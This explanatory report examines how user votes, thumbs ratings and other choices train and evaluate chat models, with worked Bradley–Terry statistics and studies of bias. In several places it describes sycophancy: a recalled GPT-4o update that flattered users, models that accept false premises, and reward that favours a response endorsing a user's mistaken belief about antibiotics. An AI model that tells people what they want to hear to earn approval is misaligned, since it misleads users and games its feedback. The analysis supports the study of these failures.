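# User choices as signals of quality in training and evaluating generative models

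## How user choices become training and evaluation data

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. The best-known examples are chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which mainly use language models to write text. To improve a model, developers need to know which of its responses are good, but most requests have no answer key. Developers therefore record what people do when they use an assistant, such as picking one response over another, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, keeping a suggested line of code, or repeating a request in different words. They convert these records into numbers, using some to train models and others to help decide whether to release a new version.

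Using choices as training and evaluation data assumes that people choose a response because it is good. *Quality* here means how well a response serves the request, including whether it is true, regardless of what the person choosing thinks of it. *Appeal* is everything about a response that makes people more likely to choose it without making it better, such as a confident tone or agreement with what they already believe. Both affect the choice, and a developer who has only the choice cannot tell how much each contributed.

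### One request, two responses

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response y to a request x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

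Because generative models sample their output randomly, the same model will usually give different responses to the same request. The responses can differ in substance as well as wording.

Suppose a user with a cold believes that antibiotics will shorten it and asks an assistant which one to take. The assistant shows her two responses and asks her to pick one. In response A, it accepts her belief and confidently recommends amoxicillin. In response B, it explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do not act on viruses, so none of them will help. She picks A, although B has much higher quality by the definition above.

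Both responses come from a model that first learned to predict text in a long stage of training. OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that this stage adjusts the model's internal parameters to make its predictions more accurate. The next stage, post-training, makes some responses more likely than others. OpenAI outlined its own version in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The developer first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, so that it learns to imitate them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the developer updates the model to make highly rated responses more probable and poorly rated ones less so. The *reward* is the number that this process is meant to increase.

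Suppose that one in five responses to requests like the one about the cold goes along with the false belief. If the reward favours those responses, training increases their share. Nobody has to check whether antibiotics work on colds unless one of the reward signals depends on it, and some may. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its published rules for model behaviour among the things it considers, along with whether users like the answers. How much users' preferences influence the model depends on the weight the developer gives them.

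### The acts that developers read

The vote between A and B is the plainest signal. There are several others.

| Act | Everyday example | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | The user with the cold picks response A over response B | A is better than B |
| Thumb | A student clicks thumbs-down on a summary that omits the end of the novel | The response was bad |
| Acceptance | A programmer presses a key to take a suggested line into her file | The suggestion was good |
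| Editing | A manager uses a drafted email but rewrites its second paragraph | The draft was good in part |
| Rephrasing | A cook asks for a recipe without dairy, gets one with butter, and asks again for "no butter, milk or cheese" | The response missed the request |
| Correction | A traveller tells a voice assistant that he meant Paris in Texas | The response was wrong, and here is the fix |
| Leaving | A man reads one answer and closes the window | He was satisfied, or he gave up |

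Votes and thumbs are *explicit feedback*, because people mean them as judgments. The rest are *implicit feedback*, acts that people do for some other purpose and that developers read as judgments. The programmer wants to finish her function and the cook wants dinner, so inferring a judgment from what they do is less reliable. Leaving can indicate either approval or disapproval.

Implicit feedback is still attractive because asking people for ratings interrupts them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched logs of real conversations for implicit feedback and sorted users' follow-up messages into praise, rephrasing, complaints with a correction, complaints without one, and requests for missing information. They count praise such as "Great job!" as implicit because users offer it unasked during the conversation, even though they mean it as a judgment.

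### From the click to a changed model

The method for using choices to change a model existed before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI adapted its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. The later steps of that procedure show how the click on response A can change a model.

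The developer first stores a *comparison*: the request, the two responses, and the person's preference for A. Many such comparisons then train a *reward model*, a second model that gives a response to a request a single numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones, under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their scores. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses to each request, so each ranking yielded between six comparisons (for four responses) and 36 (for nine).

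Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has read, which makes the method affordable. For the reinforcement learning stage, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model responded to each prompt, the reward model scored the response, and the score guided the update to the language model. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations, to limit the damage if the language model over-optimized for the reward model's scores. The click on A therefore affects the language model only indirectly, by slightly changing the reward model, which then scores answers to other requests, perhaps about sinus infections or vitamin C, from people who never saw A or B.

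People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, such as summarising, InstructGPT's outputs included made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is evidence that people's choices reflect more than appeal.

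In the same work, Ouyang and colleagues also found failures relevant to the user with the cold. When a request contained a false premise, InstructGPT sometimes accepted it. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced a paragraph of theories, with a disclaimer about the lack of evidence near the end. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises. The model also hedged at length on simple questions. They suspected this was partly because their instructions told the people ranking outputs to reward epistemic humility.

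### Users and raters

The people who ranked responses for InstructGPT were *raters*: about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, who judged answers to requests that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. The woman with the cold is a *user*. She put her own request for her own purposes and will live with the answer. (*Chooser* covers both where the difference does not matter.)

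Raters have to guess what a prompt's writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters, who saw none of the context behind a prompt, might infer an intention its writer never had. The raters' choices also reflected their instructions and the fact that they were paid. The training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. The instructions also changed between stages, from prioritizing helpfulness to the user during training to prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

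Such instructions also give raters an advantage. A rater who has no cold and isn't hoping for amoxicillin can judge the answers more calmly than the woman can, and if told to weigh truthfulness, he might well choose response B. But unlike her, he cannot know what she needs the answer for or whether a doctor has already found a bacterial infection.

Some arrangements combine the roles of user and evaluator. Google's reviewers read a subset of users' chats, assess whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, according to the privacy hub that carries the company's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote between them. They write their own questions, as users do, but many come to test models. Liu and colleagues found that conversations collected there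 were shorter and had more odd cases and ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat, a collection of logs from people who used a free chatbot for everyday work.

### The same click as an evaluation

Chatbot Arena uses votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. If the woman with the cold had voted there, her choice would have counted as a win for the model that wrote response A and a loss for the one that wrote response B. Companies make similar comparisons through A/B tests, in which the developer gives a candidate version to a small share of users and compares its results with the current version's. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of usage. If response A had come from the candidate version, her click would have counted slightly in favor of releasing it.

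Training and evaluation can both rely on user choices, which makes the evaluation a weaker check. If people tend to pick responses that confidently agree with them, training on their picks produces more of these responses, and the model scores higher on a test based on their picks. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after favourable A/B results, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

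GitHub, which Microsoft owns, trained models for its coding assistant Copilot on data from Microsoft employees' use of the tool, and reported "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages." The higher acceptance rates may well mean that the suggestions were better. But acceptance is also one of the things GitHub records for training, so the rates are not an independent measure of whether the code was correct.

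### What developers say they collect

Over 2025 and 2026, the large developers have been fairly open about when they may train on users' conversations. ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans in 2025 whether it could train its models on their chats and coding sessions, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October of that year to decide. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has allowed itself to train on data from Copilot's individual plans unless the user opts out. The data it lists include suggestions the user accepted or modified, how the user moved between a project's files, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

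Meta includes people's interactions with its AI features in its training data, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists both human-preference data and user interactions with the model as training data. A passage from the French company Mistral's technical documentation, reproduced in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists inputs and outputs from its chat product as training material. In the European Union, the template described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* requires providers to state whether they trained a model on data from user interactions.

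Companies often treat thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings separately from other chat data. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. When people who have turned off Google's setting for saving their activity submit feedback, Google collects it along with up to the last 24 hours of their chats, and uses both to improve its services and machine-learning technologies. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone with a consumer account rates a response, the company may store the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' chats by default, but it may use the chats they submit with a rating.

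These rules affect whose choices become training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all exclude business customers by default, so the choices used in training come disproportionately from private individuals. A developer may receive only those conversations that opted-out users felt strongly enough about to rate.

A company's right to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does not establish how those ratings affect its models. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* mentions, as an example, that the company's models can learn from aggregated ratings, but does not explain how. OpenAI was more specific about the GPT-4o update, saying that it used thumbs data as an additional reward signal, but it did not say how much weight that signal had.

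### What the user told the developer

The record of the woman's choice contains her request, two responses and a mark beside A. What has she told the developer?

A user with a cold asks which antibiotic to take and chooses response A, which names amoxicillin, over response B, which names none. Her choice shows that she preferred A to B, but her reason has to be inferred, and several are plausible. She may have chosen A because it answered the question as she asked it, because it agreed with her, or because she took its confident tone for competence. She may also have been unable to check either response and picked the one that matched what she already believed. Even a week later she may stand by her choice, because the cold will clear up with or without amoxicillin and she may credit the pills. The developer stores the same comparison in every one of these cases, and the reward model is trained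 to give A the higher score.

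## The statistical model that turns choices into scores

A single click shows which of two responses a person picked, but not how far apart the responses' scores should be. Suppose 100 users with colds see the same two responses, and 60 choose A, which recommends amoxicillin, over B, which advises against antibiotics. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts that 60% into a difference between the two scores.

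### From votes to a score gap

The model gives every response a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the odds of choosing A over B equal the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, A should win three votes in five:

P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number. The usual solution is to write each strength as an exponential, s = exp(r), and to call r the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives the standard form:

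P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, often written σ(r_A − r_B). Solving for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

For the 100 users, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of 0. A gap of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of votes, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

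To find the scores, a developer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. The probabilities of separate choices multiply, so it is easier to add up their logarithms:

log-likelihood = sum over all comparisons of ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If d is A's score minus B's, the log-likelihood of the 100 votes is 60 ln σ(d) + 40 ln σ(−d). It is −69.3 when d is 0, −67.3 when d is 0.41 and −71.3 when d is 1. Its slope, 60 − 100σ(d), is zero when σ(d) is 0.6, so the best-fitting gap is the one that predicts A's observed 60% share of the votes.

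A reward model is fitted in the same way, except that a network computes r from the request and the response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, with a force of 1 − σ(gap). A vote for A therefore has a force of 0.05 if the network already gave A a 95% chance of winning, and 0.8 if it gave A a 20% chance.

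Most requests in a real dataset have only one vote. A single vote has no best-fitting gap between the two scores, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens. In practice, other comparisons limit the gap because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. Developers can also penalize large scores.

### Why only differences count

Adding 100 to both scores does not change the gap between them, so every predicted vote stays the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the amount added can even differ between requests, because each comparison involves two responses to the same request. If a reward model gives 7 to an answer about colds and 3 to a poem about autumn, that does not mean the answer is better.

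The model can estimate the score gap between two responses that nobody has compared directly if a chain of comparisons connects them. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats a third response, C, in 60%, the gaps add up to 0.81 and the model predicts that A will beat C in 69%. Without such a chain, the gap can't be estimated from the votes. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from the strength of preferences as well as their direction, notes that a looser form of this limit applies to reward models. Their scores are informative only for responses, or features of responses, that are connected by similar training comparisons.

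The size of a gap also depends on how carefully people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general version of the model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × utility). Utility is how much the person values the option, and β ranges from zero, when people choose at random, to infinity, when they always choose the best option. The fitted gap is β multiplied by the difference in utility, and the votes alone don't show how large each factor is. If half of the 100 users clicked at random, 70% of the attentive half must have chosen A, and the gap among them would be 0.85 instead of 0.41.

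### One gap, many explanations

The rows below show the report's central difficulty in numbers. Each score is taken to be the sum of a response's quality and its appeal, both in the score's units. The 60% vote means that the difference in quality and the difference in appeal add up to 0.41, and every row fits that total exactly.

| Quality of A minus quality of B | Appeal of A minus appeal of B | Score gap | Predicted share choosing A |
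|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 2 | −1.59 | 0.41 | 60% |
| −1 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 60% |
| −5 | 5.41 | 0.41 | 60% |

In the first row, A is the better response and the users recognised it. In the third, A is worse by 1, but its confident agreement with the users more than makes up for that. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. The gap has a margin of error of about 0.40 with 100 votes and about 0.04 with 10,000. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because different values of the unknowns predict exactly the same data.

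Asking users how strongly they prefer A would not help either, since a person can feel strongly about a confident tone.

Information about quality from a source other than the users' choice would help. If a doctor reads both responses and says that B is better, the quality difference must be negative, which rules out the first two rows. A's advantage in appeal must then be greater than 0.41, even though the doctor gave no numerical scores.

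Developers can also change what people choose between. They could rewrite B in A's confident tone, keep its content, and have people compare the two versions of B. Any gap would then be due to tone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions of this kind, because nobody can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. (Adding measured style features, such as length, to the model relies on the same principle, and works only if they vary independently of quality.)

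Agreement is harder to isolate than tone. When a user's belief is false, a response cannot endorse it and be true. But other users hold true beliefs, such as that antibiotics can treat strep throat, and for them the agreeing response is also the accurate one. Suppose that agreement adds g to a response's score and truth adds t. If agreeing responses win 60% of votes when the belief is false and 90% when it is true, then:

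g − t = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

g + t = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

The solution is g = 1.30 and t = 0.90, so agreement sways these users more than truth does. The calculation assumes that both effects are the same for colds and sore throats. It also measures only how much truth influences the vote. How much truth matters to someone deciding whether to take a drug cannot be determined from any arrangement of votes.

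Who writes the requests also matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon. If experts write most of the requests on those topics and also judge the answers, a reward model can learn that jargon suits the topic, when it actually suits the expert. A patient who asks the same question then gets jargon too. Assigning requests to raters at random avoids this particular problem. When users judge answers to their own requests, the developer needs to know something about the users and adjust for it.

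### When the assumptions fail

The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from a model of how people choose. Each chooser perceives each response's score with some random error and picks the response whose score seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking one response over another is exactly the logistic function of the difference between their scores. This model has three assumptions: all responses to a request lie on one scale that every chooser shares, the errors are independent, and choosers can see what makes one response better than another.

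A model that puts all responses on a single scale cannot represent cyclic preferences. For example, three equal groups of users might rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

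Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases the fit converges to the scores whose predicted vote shares are closest to the real ones, on average over the pairs in the dataset. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Frequent pairs count for more in the average, so when the model is wrong, the scores depend partly on which pairs the developer collected.

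Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to guarantee that the model fits well. For each request, one source produces the winning response and a second source independently produces the losing one. The correct score for a response is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source was than the second to write it. However, the score will reflect any consistent difference between the two sources' responses, whether or not that difference makes responses better.

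Even one person's preferences may not fit on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a secure one without political freedom. A person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. The Bradley–Terry model can represent an even split only as a gap of zero between the two scores.

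The assumption that errors are independent fails when responses resemble each other. If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 2, B's share is 40%. When a copy of A with one comma moved is added, also with a strength of 3, the model extended to three responses predicts that B's share will fall to 25%. But users who preferred B to A have no reason to switch to a copy of A, so B should keep roughly 40%. Errors can also be shared across comparisons. If an InstructGPT rater misread a request, the mistake affected every comparison taken from his ranking. Treating those comparisons as separate opinions makes the scores look more certain than they are.

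The third assumption fails in the antibiotics case. Random errors cancel out over many votes, but a mistaken belief that 60 of 100 users share does not. If users cannot tell from the text whether amoxicillin works on a cold, the fitted score measures how well each response matches what they already believed. The same is true when users see only a model's final report and not the work behind it.

### Mild majorities and strongly affected minorities

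People who disagree for good reasons cause a different problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who is choosing or what instructions a rater was following.

Their example is an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions. Its developer asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 students have high incomes, find the information a slight nuisance, and lose 1 unit each. The other 20 have low incomes and gain 10 units each, because the grant may determine whether they can afford college. If the information is included, the first group loses 80 units in total and the second gains 200, an average gain of 1.2 per student.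 But the students vote 80 to 20 against it, so the response without the information gets a fitted score that is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the grant were worth 1,000 units to each low-income student, the votes and the scores would be the same.

With only two responses, the one that wins more votes gets the higher score. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if every pair is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank responses by their *Borda count*, which here means the share of votes a response wins, averaged over all its opponents. Without a penalty on large scores, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero at the best fit, which means each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. A response with a higher average win rate therefore needs a higher score.

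This ranking can contradict the majority. The antibiotics example could include a third response, C, that says the same as B in one curt sentence. Sixty users prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommends amoxicillin) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (explains) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
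| C (explains curtly) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B gets the highest fitted score because everyone prefers it to C. Its score is about 0.31 above A's, which predicts that B will win 58% of votes against A, but it actually wins 40%. Without C, the same users would have put A ahead. The accurate response, B, benefits here, but only because of how people feel about C, which nobody ranks first.

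Users who understood this could exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 users who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to give voters an incentive to do this.

Even when people disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because students' valuations vary far more when the information is included than when it is left out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. However, they do not claim that average value is always the right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme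 preferences could be dangerous.

They propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something hidden is dividing the choosers. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model was not told which comparisons were which. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. One version of the new method, which scores each response by the low end of its range, cut this to 13.4%. Its accuracy at predicting which response raters found more helpful fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The test covered only how the reward models scored pairs of responses, and no chatbot was trained on the scores. The method also relies on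 disagreement among the raters. If nearly all of them share a false belief about antibiotics, the range for A will be narrow and give no warning.

### What a person wants and how she errs

The table of quality and appeal is a special case of an argument in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

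The user who chose A may want to recover and be wrong about antibiotics. She may want exactly what she did and have chosen perfectly. She may want nothing and have clicked out of habit. She may even want to stay ill, but be so bad at pursuing her aims that she reliably does the opposite of what would achieve them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would do in every situation, and even then the ambiguity remains.

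The last two explanations sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can't be ruled out by preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do with absurd hypotheses. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. "She wants exactly what she does" takes hardly more than a description of her behaviour. They conjecture that an explanation people would find sensible is longer, because it must also specify her biases, including how strong each is and when it operates. They support this with evidence about how complicated and variable human judgments of rationality are. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so preferring simplicity can't even rule out the idea that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want. This reversal argument is close to a proof,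 given a reasonable programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who uses behaviour to infer what people want needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. They see "no reason for despair", because many options lie between assuming that people err only at random and assuming only that the simplest explanation is right. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough. People judge one another's aims and errors all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must already share some normative assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model already makes one by assuming that people's choices depart from what they want only at random, which implies that A is better if it gets 60% of the choices.

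*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two fairly modest assumptions that each avoid the impossibility result in principle. One is that the agent is close to optimal, and the other is that the observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks. In experiments with simulated agents navigating a grid, learning an agent's biases from data worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it.

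Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They show that a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof places the error on exactly the actions in the dataset, which they think is unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. The condition means, roughly, that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. It can fail even in a simple navigation problem, though they found that many natural biases satisfy it. Their experiments in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, which include data from real people, support the result.

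A known bias can even make choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about those rewards from its move. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

These results are a good reason to make modest assumptions when the kinds of error are reasonably well understood, but they are less reassuring for votes on chatbot responses. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model of the human were right, which sets aside the problem of quality and appeal. The model of the human may also be badly wrong. If A is worse than B by 1, a developer who assumes that appeal plays no part would expect 27% of users to choose A, but 60% do. A bound that grows with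 the size of this error guarantees little.

For the antibiotics question, it is enough to assume that people with colds want to recover and that most of them cannot tell from reading a response whether a drug will help. Almost everyone would accept this assumption, and it makes the third row of the table far more plausible than the first. But it relies on general knowledge about medicine and people, so a developer would need a different assumption for legal advice or poetry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general one, that people's mistakes mostly come from using limited time and attention sensibly. If so, a choice made after long thought should count as stronger evidence of what someone wants than a quick one.

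### The older dispute in economics

Economists argued about whether choices show what is good for people long before reward models existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what became the theory of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the first is "revealed preferred" to the second. A consistent shopper will not buy the second when she can afford the first. The theory appealed to economists because they could study demand without claiming to know anything about pleasure or satisfaction.

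In older theories, people's choices followed from preferences that had some content, such as a wish for more pleasure. Revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, instead starts from choices and treats preference as a formal way of representing them. On this reading, "she chose what she preferred" is true by definition and does not by itself show whether she is better off.

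In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Amartya Sen objected that a person's choices need not track her welfare. In a later essay, *Rational fools*, he criticised defining people as maximisers of their own utility whatever they do, which reduces rational choice to internal consistency. The user with the cold could choose amoxicillin over an explanation every winter for 20 years and be consistent, even though the drug would never help her.

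Economists kept using revealed preference because people usually know more about their own circumstances than an expert or a company does, and overruling their choices for their own good can go badly wrong. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. When a user picks the shorter of two accurate recipes, her choice is probably the best evidence of which one serves her. Armstrong and Mindermann call the theory an often acceptable approximation, which seems right, but it is much less acceptable when the choice depends on a fact the person has wrong.

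Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the criticism to AI. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. The user prefers A because she wants to feel better and believes that amoxicillin will help. If she learned that antibiotics do not act on viruses, she would probably lose the preference but still want to feel better. The click used to train a reward model records her preference but not the reasons behind it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that conversations with an AI system also help to form preferences. An assistant that keeps recommending antibiotics for colds may lead more users to ask for them, and a developer who measures only whether users get what they prefer would count that as success.

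Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, instead of matching preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. They present this as a research agenda. Part of it is easy to put into practice, since developers can ask raters whether a response is right about antibiotics and viruses instead of which response they prefer. Agreeing on a standard is harder for a eulogy or advice about a marriage, because the person asking may be the only one who knows what a good answer would be.

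## What sways a choice between two responses

A Bradley–Terry fit gives only the sum of quality and appeal. To find out how much appeal contributes, researchers have changed an option's position or wording and checked whether people's choices changed. Some of the most careful early work was on web search, where researchers hoped to use clicks to improve rankings.

### Clicks on search results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students who were using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google usually puts the better result first, so this could simply have been good judgment. To check, Joachims and colleagues ran a second round in which one group saw Google's own order,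 another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. A program made these changes without any of the students suspecting.

Separate judges had ranked the results by how relevant they looked. When the first result in Google's order was the more relevant of the top two, students who clicked on only one chose the first in 19 of 20 cases. When the second was more relevant, they still chose the first in 5 of 7 cases, and students in the swapped group did so in 10 of 17. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people click on the top result partly because the search engine put it there, which Joachims and colleagues call *trust bias*.

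Clicks also depended on the other results on the page. When the list was reversed, students clicked on results that the judges had ranked lower, at 3.27 on average instead of 2.67. A click meant that a result looked like the best of those the student had seen, but that result could still be poor.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is weak evidence that a result is relevant, but fairly good evidence that it is more relevant than one the user saw and skipped. If a student skipped the second result and clicked on the third, the researchers inferred that she preferred the third. These inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while the judges matched one another 89.5% of the time. The method works because it counts a click only when the user skipped a higher-ranked result. A rule that assumes a clicked result is better than the one just below it would have matched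 the judges 62.4% of the time even if every student had blindly clicked on the top result.

### What a side-by-side vote records

A vote between two responses compares them directly, and the designers of the vote can control where each response appears. On Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, visitors can vote for either response or declare a tie. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks in the spring of 2025. The site placed the two models on the left and right at random, so a habit of picking the left-hand response cannot favour either model in the long run. The habit still adds noise, because a visitor who always clicks left is choosing between the models at random.

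The voters were among 11,650 users in 136 countries, who wrote 58% of their prompts in English. There were about half as many votes as conversations, and Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who vote may not be typical. The published record contains the conversation, the names of the models, the web pages they retrieved and the vote, but not the voter's reason for it.

Raters, unlike most visitors, follow detailed instructions, which change what their choices measure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid raters score responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group was told to check the same responses for a list of errors, looking up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and then give an overall score. The second group's overall scores tracked the errors more closely. However, these raters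 had little time to look things up. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical check took less than three minutes.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests carried a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others carried one to sound cautious and uncertain. Raters marked factual errors, and the three authors carefully checked a sample themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

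| Hidden instruction | Responses that raters marked as factually wrong | Responses that the authors marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors but looked the most accurate to raters. Raters marked about one error in assertive responses for every eleven the authors marked, compared with more than one for every two in cautious responses. These ratios are rough because the authors checked only a sample and raters can also mark a correct response as wrong. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which helps explain why they had fewer errors. Complex language had no comparable effect on raters, who marked factual errors in 4.4% of the complex responses and 5.1% of the simple ones.

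More assertive responses also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to tone, since good responses may also sound more assertive.

Even when raters are asked whether a response is accurate, rather than which response they prefer, its other qualities can sway their answers. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different request. The raters gave it a lower overall score more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, although whether a statement is true does not depend on the request. Their poor impression of the whole response probably influenced how they judged its accuracy.

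All five models are from 2023 or earlier, and current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these. But the bias was in the readers, and there is no obvious reason why better models would have removed it.

### Length and how to adjust for it

People also tend to choose longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined datasets used to train reward models. In one, raters had compared long answers to general questions, and the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. In another, where preferences came from upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time.

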